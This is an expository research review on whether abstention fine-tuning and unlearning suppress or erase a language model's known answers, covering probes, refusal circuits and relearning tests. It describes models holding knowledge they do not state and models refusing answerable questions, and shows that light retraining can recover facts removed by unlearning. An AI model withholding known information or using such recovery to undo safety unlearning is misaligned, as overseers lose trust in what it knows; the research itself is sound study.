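External scores come from the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. Internal scores come from a probe applied to the model's activations while it processes the question and the candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal scores give a clearly higher average K than any external score.

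One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. The answer is Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a 76% probability. Two correct candidates and four wrong ones made eight correct-wrong pairs. The correct candidate scored higher in three pairs when the score was the probability of writing it (K = 0.375), in five when the model judged each candidate (K = 0.625), and in all eight with the probe. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers.

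Gekhman and colleagues ran this comparison on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They used three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers per question, adding the reference answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on separate facts, mostly ones the model could answer, so that the activations would contain something to learn from.

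The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for every model and question type. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative increases in K, not shares of facts that were hidden. If the best external score gave a K of 0.5, a 40% gap would put the internal K at 0.7.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these successes may be luck, since a random ranking of one correct answer and nine wrong ones puts the correct one first 10% of the time. But 1,000 wrong attempts will often include many more than nine different wrong answers, which makes it less likely that the correct one would rank first by chance.

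These were ordinary chat models, not models tuned to abstain, and where they had hidden knowledge they gave wrong answers instead of refusing. The results still matter for interpreting a forced-answer test, because a tuned model that gives the wrong nationality for Parvanov may still have enough information to recognise the right one. The starting model may also have hidden knowledge, so a high K after tuning means little without the K from before tuning.

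The method would adapt easily to abstention. The candidate answers could come from the starting model, since the tuned one would mostly refuse, and the starting model's probe could score them in both models. If K stayed the same on the declined questions, the tuned model would still distinguish right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

However, recognising an answer is less useful than producing it. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the correct answer to sets of candidates that lacked it, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't do that.

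### Features for familiar names

If abstention is separate from recall, it should be possible to make a model decline a known question without changing its weights. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) by changing the model's activations. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space.

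They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Across all four subjects, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the unknown-name features responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

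Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model and then tested them in the chat version, whose training included refusals meant to reduce made-up answers. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter model made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known player. As a control, they strengthened random features by the same amount. Refusals fell sharply when they changed the weights so that the model could no longer write to the unknown-name feature's direction.

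The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. The intervention was also about twice the size of the activations it altered. The experiment shows that changing a model's activations alone can make it withhold a known answer, but not that abstention fine-tuning works this way.

The unknown-name feature also affected how the model retrieves facts, not only whether it refuses. In Gemma 2, certain attention heads, components that move information between words, retrieve facts about a name and move them to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was familiar. If abstention fine-tuning has the same effect, a tuned model could fail a forced-answer test because it does not retrieve a fact that its weights still hold.

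Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic, seems to have a related mechanism in which declining is the default. Features that promote "I can't answer" activate whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. Weakening the known-answer features on a question about Michael Jordan's sport sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make the model refuse the question, so these features are only part of the mechanism.

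A model can also recognize a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. Parvanov would count as a known name for a model that knows his nationality and office, but the model might not know where he was born. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked separately for features that predict whether the answer will be right. The best one in a small Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.732, which is well above chance but far from reliable on a single question.

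### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components that decide between answering and abstaining. They measured the decision just before the first word of the reply:

margin = score of the likeliest word that starts an answer − score of the likeliest word that starts an abstention

A positive margin favours answering. In 97.6% of cases, the margin's sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained. The study tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions.

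To find the components behind the margin, Nguyen and colleagues gave each attention head and each multilayer perceptron (the other main building block of these models) an adjustable gate between 0 and 1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them all. They classed components as abstention-promoting if their gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open, and as commitment-promoting if their gates stayed open despite the pressure to close. Together these made up between 2% and 12% of each model's components. The commitment-promoting ones tended to come earlier in the model.

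The next table shows the average effect of amplifying either group up to threefold. A false abstention is a preference for declining an answerable question, and a false commitment is a preference for answering an unanswerable one.

| | False abstentions | False commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |

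Removing components gave less clear results. Removing the abstention components flipped 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, which fits their label. But removing the commitment components also produced more flips towards answering (31.7%) than towards abstaining (3.4%), the opposite of what their name suggests. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, lowering its AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 after removing equal numbers of random components. The commitment components therefore seem to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart instead of simply pushing it to answer.

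Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network to make the decision from the circuit's activity. It cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7% and was right 81.4% of the time. A network of the same size that read random components outside the circuit was right only about 69% of the time, roughly the same as the margin alone. So in many of the mistaken abstentions, the models' activations contained usable evidence that the question was answerable.

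"Answerable" here usually means that the question has a definite answer or that the accompanying text contains it. The study did not check which answers the models knew, and it did not grade the answers they would have given after amplification. Amplifying the commitment components tenfold almost eliminated false abstentions. But once the model's normalisation step rescales the activations, the amplified signal outweighs nearly everything else, so the model might begin an answer without access to the information it needs to finish it.

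### Do confidence and recall use the same parts of the model?

Teplica and colleagues studied whether the signals that feed into the decision to abstain are separate from recall. Evidence that researchers can move the decision does not show this. They ran each question normally, then with the input for the subject's name replaced with zeros, and then with the zeros still in place but the activations at one location restored from the normal run. A location mattered for recall if restoring it brought back the correct answer, and for confidence if restoring it brought back the probe's confidence.

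The same locations mostly mattered for both recall and confidence. The researchers also switched off layers, one at a time and in random groups, in eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Again, the model's accuracy and the probe's confidence largely responded to the same changes. Some overlap is expected because erasing a name removes information that both recall and confidence need. Still, the results are evidence against a wholly separate system for assessing what the model knows.

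This suggests a more limited separation, in which recall may supply both the answer and a confidence signal, and later components may use that signal to decide whether to answer. Damage to recall would then often weaken the signal too, so a confidence signal that survives abstention fine-tuning would be some evidence that the answer has survived.

One exception from Teplica and colleagues shows why it would not be proof. When the model was asked who owns Google Street View, restoring the activations at the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but made the correct answer, Google, less likely than it had been with the name erased.

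### Knowledge refusals and safety refusals

Chat models also refuse requests for safety reasons, and abstention fine-tuning may use the same internal mechanisms. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares the two kinds of refusal in three models, before and after the same training procedure. That procedure used CRaFT for knowledge-based refusals, then safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

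The comparison used 213 sets of four prompts with similar topics and wording. In each set, one prompt called for a refusal for lack of knowledge and another called for a refusal for safety. The other two were closely matched versions of these that the models answered. The direction for each kind of refusal was the activations for the refused prompt minus those for its answered version, averaged over all the sets.

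The two directions were closely aligned. At the layer where they were closest, their cosine similarity was 0.71 to 0.79 before the extra training and 0.70 to 0.75 afterwards, whereas unrelated directions would be near 0. The two kinds of refusal differed markedly only in the last layers. Probes confirmed that the two kinds overlap but are not the same. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 81–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy.

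In a causal test, adding either direction to a model's activations generally made it refuse more prompts that it would otherwise have answered. The effect was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. The effect of adding random directions did not explain the increase. As in the experiments by Ferrando and colleagues, the weights stayed the same, so adding a refusal signal can be enough to make a model withhold an answer.

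The similar alignment before and after training suggests that training mostly reused an existing refusal mechanism. But the knowledge refusals concerned fictional or otherwise unverifiable subjects, so the models had no known answers to keep or lose. The study also trained new probes for each model. It is therefore better evidence of how a model refuses than of whether it retains known answers.

### Why the order of training matters

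The same study has more direct evidence about known answers. The table shows the share of TriviaQA questions each model answered correctly, with the share it refused in brackets.

| Model | Start | CRaFT only | CRaFT, then safety | Safety, then CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1% (17.2%) | 51.6% (39.7%) | 57.5% (30.5%) | 42.2% (49.5%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.3% (24.5%) | 43.8% (45.2%) | 44.8% (43.6%) | 41.1% (43.6%) |
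| Gemma 2 9B | 68.2% (12.2%) | 53.3% (37.5%) | 67.5% (23.7%) | 43.6% (44.9%) |

CRaFT lowered Gemma's share of correct answers by 15 points. With safety training afterwards, the share was only 0.7 points below the starting model's. Safety examples are unlikely to have retaught the model thousands of trivia answers, so most of the missing answers must have survived CRaFT. Llama recovered about half of its 11.5-point drop. Its refusals fell by 9.2 points, while correct answers rose by 5.9 points and wrong ones by 3.3.

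The study did not follow individual questions, so these are net changes. Gemma may have gained some answers it had never given before and permanently lost others, although it would be quite a coincidence if the gains almost made up for the losses.

When safety training came first, Llama's correct answers fell by 20.9 points from their starting level, its wrong answers fell by 11.5 points, and its refusals rose by 32.4 points. On balance, refusals, not errors, replaced the lost correct answers. This is consistent with suppression, but only a forced-answer test could show whether Llama would still answer the refused questions correctly.

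The broad suppression mentioned earlier may explain the last column, but it does not explain why safety training restored correct answers after CRaFT. The same kind of training cut correct answers from 68.2% to 45.5% when applied directly to the starting version of Gemma. Although the cause of the recovery is unclear, it is good evidence that the answers were not lost.

### What else could a probe be reading?

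A probe can score well without detecting whether the model knows a particular answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 90% of questions about presidents and 10% of questions about obscure songs, and a test contains equal numbers of both. A probe that detects only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.90, but it would do no better than chance within either topic.

The same problem affects tests of answerability. SelfAware, a common dataset for these tests, takes its answerable questions from existing question sets, while its unanswerable ones include hypothetical and subjective questions, so a probe could separate many of them by style. Matched prompts, like those in the comparison of refusals, reduce this problem. Ranking several answers to one question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, avoids it more completely because the question's topic and difficulty are the same for every candidate.

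Even then, the probe may give high scores to answers that are plausible in general. If most of the songs in a test came from a few large record labels, it could do well by scoring the names of those labels highly. One check is to pair the same candidates with a different question. If the probe still scores "Bulgaria" highest when the question is about a Romanian president, it has not found the association between Bulgaria and Parvanov.

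The probe may also learn the task from its own training data instead of reading something the model already represents. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise a small training set. Testing on separate facts guards against this, as does training an identical probe on shuffled labels to see how well it does with no real signal. In the comparison of refusals, a probe that detected refusals of either kind beat its shuffled-label version by about 0.45 in AUROC, but the margin was only about 0.11 for a probe that distinguished knowledge refusals from safety refusals.

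In a model tuned to abstain, a probe may also detect only that the model is about to refuse. Testing the probe only on questions that the tuned model declines helps rule this out. These will include questions the starting model reliably answered correctly and questions it got wrong. Since the tuned model refuses them all, the decision to refuse cannot separate the two groups, although its strength might. A probe that still separates them is more likely to have detected knowledge that remains in the model.

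### When probes disagree

Different methods for detecting knowledge can give different results on the same model. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal et al., 2025) compared six of them on multiple-choice questions. One used a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. The others relied on the model's answers or output probabilities, for example by asking for its confidence or adding a "none of the above" option. In the worst case, two methods gave the same result about whether the model knew the answer on only 7% of the questions.

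Much of this disagreement comes from where each method sets its threshold for calling an answer known. If two methods rank 100 questions in the same order, but one calls the top 95 known and the other only the top 5, they agree on just 10 questions. Comparing their rankings, for example by AUROC, would show that they contain the same information.

Different cut-offs cannot explain all the inconsistency, because individual methods' verdicts also changed after small prompt changes that should not affect the model's knowledge. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the hidden-state classifier gave the same verdict for 77–80% of MMLU questions after Zhao and colleagues added typos. The figure dropped to 56–63% when they put one worked example before the question.

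This matters when comparing a starting model with a tuned one, because many studies give the two models different prompts, and a drop in a probe's score might be due to the prompt. Both models need the same prompts, preferably in several wordings, and the score should change more between models than between wordings.

Finally, a probe may find information that the model never uses. Changing the signal and observing the model's behaviour can test this, as long as random changes of the same size don't have the same effect. The interventions by Ferrando and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues pass this test for the decision to abstain. An equivalent test for the content of an answer would weaken the refusal signal and check whether the tuned model writes "Bulgaria" on its own. Grading the resulting answers would show whether they are still usable, which a probe that only recognises the correct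 answer cannot show.

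## Does a little further training bring withheld answers back?

Light fine-tuning can test whether a tuned model can still write an answer that a probe detects. Suppose the model declines the Parvanov question and 199 others that the starting model reliably answered. A researcher trains it for a few steps on 100 of the other questions with their correct answers, then asks about Parvanov. If the model now answers "Bulgaria", it either had the answer stored or made a lucky guess.

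The test relies on the declined questions having something in common. If abstention fine-tuning made the model more likely to decline in general, training on a few examples of answering could reverse that for all 200 questions, but it could not rebuild a lost association, such as the one between Parvanov and Bulgaria.

### Separate facts and a model that never knew them

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set out the controls this test needs. They studied unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget chosen facts. They split the facts into five parts, retrained the unlearned model on four (628 multiple-choice questions) and tested it on the fifth (157 questions). The facts had to be independent, so that the model could not infer the tested ones from the others. They divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth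 part by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pre-training, this ratio was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, so most of the facts were still in the weights. The ratio was below 35% for two of the methods when the facts were invented birthdays that the model had learned in earlier fine-tuning. Known answers in abstention studies mostly come from pre-training, so the higher figure is more relevant.

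Two checks support the method. A model that had never seen the invented birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the retraining, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, so the retraining itself revealed very little about the answers. Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they knew some birthdays were hidden. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, then froze those layers and trained the second half to withhold some birthdays and still give others. Accuracy on the hidden ones fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

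The same controls might produce these results for the 200 declined questions. After training on 100 of them, the tuned model answers 85 of the other 100 correctly, and the starting model answers 94 after the same training. The tuned model also correctly answers 4 of 100 similar questions that the starting model always got wrong. About 90% of the answers (85/94) have come back, and luck can explain only a few of them.

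A test that fails to bring answers back is harder to interpret because, as Deeb and Roger point out, training on some facts might not uncover the others if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model.

### How much does relearning speed reveal?

Another approach is to train the model on the missing fact itself and count the steps until the model can produce it again. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) provides one for Qwen2.5-1.5B, using invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium".

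For each fact, such as one linking "Myrorak" to the element "zoridium", Zhou compared three training histories. In the first, the model saw the fact stated. In the second, it saw the two words in other sentences but never together. In the third, it learned a wrong element for Myrorak. The model then trained on about 3,000 other new facts, which made it partly forget the earlier ones. Finally, Zhou taught it the correct fact.

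In all three training runs, the model relearned facts it had once learned faster than it learned facts it had never seen stated. Having learned a wrong element gave no such advantage, so the benefit seems to come from the association itself and not from practice with similar questions. The benefit was small, since a new fact took just under four updates to reach 90% probability among eight possible answers, and earlier learning reduced that by about 0.7 of an update, or 18%.

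Models learn facts slowly from mixed text, but every update in this experiment used only two statements of the fact being taught. If "Bulgaria" returns after four updates on the Parvanov question, the model may have learned it during those updates. The speed of recovery can be evidence that answers were still stored only if it is averaged over many facts and compared with the speed of learning matched facts the model never knew.

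Slow relearning can also mislead, because the information may still be intact. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned to generate sequences by a set of rules before fine-tuning suppressed some of those rules. Longer fine-tuning made the rules slower to relearn, and this slowdown began while a probe could still read the relevant information almost perfectly. Relearning the lowest level of rules even took longer than learning it from scratch, because training first had to undo the suppression. Heavy abstention training might delay the return of an intact answer in the same way.

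### Has anyone tested abstention-tuned models?

No published study appears to have fully tested this on a model after abstention fine-tuning, using separate training and test questions and comparing the result with the starting model. Two results described earlier come closest. After CRaFT reduced Gemma's correct trivia answers, safety training with no trivia questions brought them back almost to their starting level. The 7-billion-parameter model that stopped answering during Che and colleagues' reward training began answering held-out questions again as the training continued, but only after thousands of steps.

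Both results favour suppression. The Gemma result is closer to light fine-tuning, but it comes from overall accuracies, not individual questions. The rest of the evidence comes from models that lost something other than willingness to answer, or that researchers trained to forget.

### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave the name "spurious forgetting" to a drop in performance that looks like lost knowledge but isn't. They pre-trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer, and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

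To find out whether the facts had survived, they took copies of the model from throughout this training, fine-tuned each on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the tested half was nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for the copy from the end. Since the biographies were invented, training on one half could hardly have taught the model the answers to the other. This was far more training than a few steps, but the amount matters less when none of it contains the tested facts.

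Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how training on one set of facts can hide and then restore another. In their simplified model, each fact has a key, which represents its subject, and all the keys have a shared component of strength α. While the model learns new facts, the internal state h of every old fact changes at approximately the rate

dh/dt = −α × (average error signal from the new facts)

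The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old states move together. This shift pushes the model towards the answers common among the new facts but leaves the old facts distinguishable from one another. Reversing it makes most of the old facts readable again. Separate changes to individual facts also build up, more slowly, and cause lasting loss.

Palit and colleagues trained a larger model on new biographies whose answers resembled only some of the old ones. Recall of the other old answers collapsed and then partly recovered, although the new training data did not include those facts. In a pre-trained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update also restored recall of old facts.

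Abstention fine-tuning seems likely to cause a shared movement of this kind, because all its "I don't know" examples push the model towards the same few words. If so, a little training on other questions should reverse it. Palit and colleagues did not test this, and their new examples taught facts instead of refusals.

### The reverse case

Fine-tuning can also make a model stop declining questions it should decline. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, produced this effect in Llama 3.1 8B by training it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Further training on abstention examples of the kind used in R-Tuning substantially restored the model's ability to abstain within 60 updates.

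The speed of this recovery is only moderate evidence that the ability to abstain had survived, because the 60 updates taught abstention directly. A model that had never learned to abstain might have learned just as quickly, but Shi and colleagues did not test one.

Some of the recovery may also have been a general increase in refusals. In a comparison of repair methods, the same type of training raised the F1 score for identifying unanswerable questions on the FalseQA benchmark from 56.5 to 68.6. But if half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything scores 66.7. The difference between the refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions fell from 23.3 to 20.9 percentage points.

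The probes provide stronger evidence. Shi and colleagues trained them on the starting model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned model, and they still worked well. The signal that separates the two kinds of question had therefore survived in much the same form, even though the model's behaviour had changed. *SEAT* reported the opposite after training a Llama 3 model on invented facts, so whether the signal survives may depend on what the fine-tuning teaches.

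This supports part of the case for suppression after abstention fine-tuning, namely that training can change whether a model declines to answer without changing the internal information the decision should depend on. It does not show whether the answers to particular questions remain in the model.

### A gap that prompting could not close

In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) studied a skill instead of stored facts, but fixed the criteria for suppression and loss before the experiments. The starting model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, solved about 95% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Sheikh trained one copy on 579 of the model's own correct solutions, each repeated about eight times, and another on 4,480 different solutions, each seen once. Both copies still solved about 95% of the problems.

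After twenty updates of intensive training on everyday instructions, the copy trained on repeated solutions solved only 59.3%, while the other copy still solved 94.7%. When the later training instead rewarded bare answers, the first copy's accuracy fell to 22.5%. Sheikh made the models begin every reply by reasoning, so the first copy was not failing merely because it skipped the reasoning. A forced-answer test rules out abstention in much the same way.

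In the first recovery attempt, Sheikh prompted the damaged copy to continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever it stopped early. This recovered 41% of the extra loss after the instruction training and 6.5% after the bare-answer training. Both results counted as lost competence under the criterion set in advance, which required at least half of the loss to remain.

Further training led to the opposite conclusion, that the answers were suppressed rather than lost. Sheikh trained the copy damaged by the instructions on correct solutions to new problems and measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two copies closed. The criterion for suppression was closing 75% of the gap within five updates. One update raised the damaged copy's accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates, using 160 examples in total, closed 98% of the gap.

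The damaged copies might have learned some mathematics from those 160 examples, so Sheikh also trained them on replies to general chat prompts, which showed how to reason before answering but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates on these replies closed 98% of the gap after the instruction training and 97% after the bare-answer training. The copies had evidently kept most of their mathematical ability, though they would have seemed to have lost it if tested only by prompting.

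All this training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, points out that such training can't truly erase what a model knows, because the original weights do not change. The same is true of abstention fine-tuning with LoRA, because removing the added weights restores the starting model and its answers. It is uncertain whether the answers are still usable while the added weights are in place. Sheikh's result suggests that they can become usable again with little training. Full fine-tuning might cause more lasting damage, because it can overwrite the original weights.

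### Models trained to say "No idea"

The clearest potential counterexample comes from unlearning. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B to reply "No idea" to 100 questions about five historical topics, including the Challenger disaster and the Cod Wars. Their method, JensUn, also trains the model to keep its original replies to related questions. It is named after the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

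Singh and colleagues asked each question in many wordings and counted the answer as known if any reply was correct. By this measure, the original model got 76% of the questions right. The next table shows the percentage after unlearning, and after further training that did not include the answers to these questions.

| Method and unlearning steps | After unlearning | After training on unrelated data | After training on related questions |
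|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, 200 | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL-Div, 200 | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU, 200 | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

KL-Div replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the KL divergence. With a fixed target such as "No idea", this is the usual loss for training a model to imitate written examples, so KL-Div is probably the closest of these methods to supervised abstention fine-tuning. Training on related questions brought back about two thirds of the answers KL-Div had removed, so most of them had only been hidden.

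JensUn was much more resistant, especially after 400 steps. In a test closer to the one by Deeb and Roger, Singh and colleagues retrained a JensUn model on the forgotten answers for two of the five topics and tested it on the other three. It gave 5% of those answers correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 15% after 1,000. The model could hardly have learned these from answers about other topics, so some must still have been stored. It is unclear what happened to the rest.

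The longer training may have caused this resistance by erasing the associations, or by making the refusal too strong for ordinary retraining to undo. Another factor is that JensUn disrupts the reply itself. In a follow-up, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that after a JensUn model had unlearned four topics in turn, 77% of its replies to the targeted questions were gibberish. A model that can't finish a sensible reply will fail the test whether or not it has the answer.

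The new version, JensUn++, eliminates the gibberish by training the model to switch to a proper refusal even after it has begun to give the correct answer. After unlearning all four topics, the model gave 3% of the targeted answers, down from 95%. It also recovered none of the answers about the first three topics while unlearning the later ones. But those later stages were largely more refusal training, so they were a weak test of whether the answers could return.

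These results show that training a model to say it doesn't know can make known answers very hard to bring back. Ordinary abstention fine-tuning trains against known answers less strongly, though. JensUn repeatedly trains the model to refuse questions it can answer, in several wordings. In most supervised abstention training, refusals only spread to known questions from other questions the model was trained to refuse. Ordinary training is most like JensUn when the sorting test mislabels a known question as unknown, because the model is then trained directly to refuse a question it can answer.

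### Reviving erased knowledge in a small network

When further training doesn't bring an answer back, nobody can check directly whether a large language model still stores it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used two-layer networks small enough to check. Each network learned to recognise several logical clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true", which were visibly encoded in its weights.

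Kodama and colleagues used three methods to erase one clause from a network. Gradient ascent trains the network to get the clause wrong. The task-vector method measures how extra training on the clause changes the weights, then applies the opposite change. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original using only data that leaves out the clause, which makes the student similar to a network that never learned it. The researchers then trained each network on only the other clauses, for up to 60 passes through the data, and counted the erased clause as revived if the network recognised at least 80% of its examples.

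| Erasure method | Clause revived by training on others | Median passes when revived | Change in the encoding (0 = none, 1 = unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% of runs | 37 | 0.000–0.002 |
| Task vector | 83% of runs | 14 | 0.004–0.017 |
| Distillation | 0% of runs | none | 0.989–1.013 |

Where the original encoding survived, training on other clauses could bring back an erased clause. After task-vector erasure, nearly all of the weight change during this training lay along the line between the erased and original weights. Because random changes would not follow that line so closely, Kodama and colleagues conclude that the training moved the network back towards its original state. They suggest that the clauses rely on some of the same features, which training on any of them helps to restore.

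The distilled networks behaved as a model without the knowledge should. They never recovered the clause when trained on the others. When trained on the clause itself, they took a median of 17 passes to learn it, compared with 7 after gradient ascent and 10 after the task-vector method.

The test can miss knowledge that the model still stores. Gradient ascent left the encoding almost unchanged, yet training on the other clauses failed to restore the erased one in 54% of runs.

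## When does fine-tuning damage the answers themselves?

As in the small networks, an answer can fail to come back and still be in the weights. To show loss, a researcher needs evidence that training changed the stored information itself. This can happen when random changes to the weights build up over long training and blur old representations, or when new facts interfere with similar old ones.

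### Damage from long training

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* tracked a model's outputs and internal representations separately. The study used an artificial grammar in which one symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and so on through four levels to a sequence of 16. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, like six ways of phrasing one idea. A small transformer first learned the grammar, then was fine-tuned on sequences that used only three of each symbol's six expansions. The other three no longer appeared in the training data, but nothing in the training penalised them.

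To measure outputs, the researchers had the model write sequences and counted how often it used a deleted rule. To measure representations, they swapped a kept expansion in a sequence for a deleted one with the same meaning and compared the model's activations. Similar activations meant the model still treated the two as equivalent. As a second check, they trained a probe on kept rules only and tested whether it could identify the symbol behind a deleted expansion.

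Deleted rules soon fell from about half of the model's output to almost none, while their representations hardly changed. These representations began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training steps. Until then, the model could still interpret deleted rules that appeared earlier in a sequence and use them to predict what came next.

The two processes also responded differently to the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. If successive updates push a weight in the same direction, t updates move it by about ηt. If their directions are random, they partly cancel and move it by only about η√t. A change of size D therefore takes about

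D/η steps if the updates agree, or (D/η)² steps if they are random

Suppression followed the first formula and the decay of representations followed the second, so halving the learning rate doubles the time to suppression and quadruples the time to forgetting. For example, if suppression took 100 steps and forgetting took 10,000, halving the rate would change these to 200 and 40,000. A lower rate therefore lengthens the period in which the model still represents something it has stopped using.

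To confirm that random drift caused the decay, the researchers changed the training so that it no longer lowered the probability of symbols that were already very unlikely. The representations still decayed on the same schedule.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made the representations decay sooner when it was strong enough. Anchoring, which pulls each weight back towards its original value, delayed the representations' decay or prevented it for the whole run. Neither changed how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules, because that required only a small change in the weights.

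A 34-million-parameter model trained on mixed English and French text behaved similarly when fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, it had almost stopped writing French. After about step 100, its activations for French sentences became more like those for the same words in random order, a sign that it was losing the sentences' meaning. When the researchers resumed bilingual training from step 100, French returned almost immediately. When they resumed it from step 1,000 or later, the model took nearly as long to relearn French as a model trained only on English took to learn it. The change in activations and the slow relearning together are much better evidence of loss than either would be alone.

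The gap between the two timescales was far smaller here than in the grammar. In two larger models fine-tuned on one style of code formatting, the gap appeared only in some cases. Abstention fine-tuning is also a different task, because it adds a new reply while continuing to train many of the old ones, whereas these experiments only removed material. The step counts don't transfer to larger models.

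Still, the results suggest that a model that stops answering early in training has probably kept its answers, and that the risk of damage grows with longer training and higher learning rates. The reward experiments by Che and colleagues fit this pattern, since their small model stopped answering long before its forced answers became slightly less accurate.

### Damage from new facts

The strongest evidence of damage in ordinary language models comes from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Qwen2.5-1.5B simple factual questions 20 times each, with different example questions in the prompt, and sorted the questions by how often it answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts it had always got right and 8,000 it had never got right, and tested it on other facts it had always got right.

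Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%. The damage therefore came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same effect, ending at 85–86% with new facts and 95–97% without them.

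Accuracy fell more on less secure knowledge, from about 64% to 43% on questions that the starting model answered correctly with only some of the prompts. Training only on well-known facts also reduced accuracy on facts the model could barely recall, from about 16% to 5%. A model should usually decline such questions anyway, but a researcher who counts them as known could mistake this drop for damage to reliable answers.

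To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of made-up places. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more similar to those of real places.

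They attribute the damage to the same kind of spread between similar questions that carried refusals from one Chicago airport to the other. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two names produce similar activations. Once "Greece" scores higher than "Italy", the model starts to give the wrong country for Milan. If "Italy" led by 3 points and now trails by 1, the forced answer is wrong, but "Italy" may still rank second, so the association is weaker but not gone. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the forgetting they measured may be a failure to recall facts that the model still stores.

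Palit and colleagues distinguish between a shared, reversible shift and lasting changes to individual facts. In the experiments with realistic names, the old facts' representations moved relative to one another, which suggests some lasting damage.

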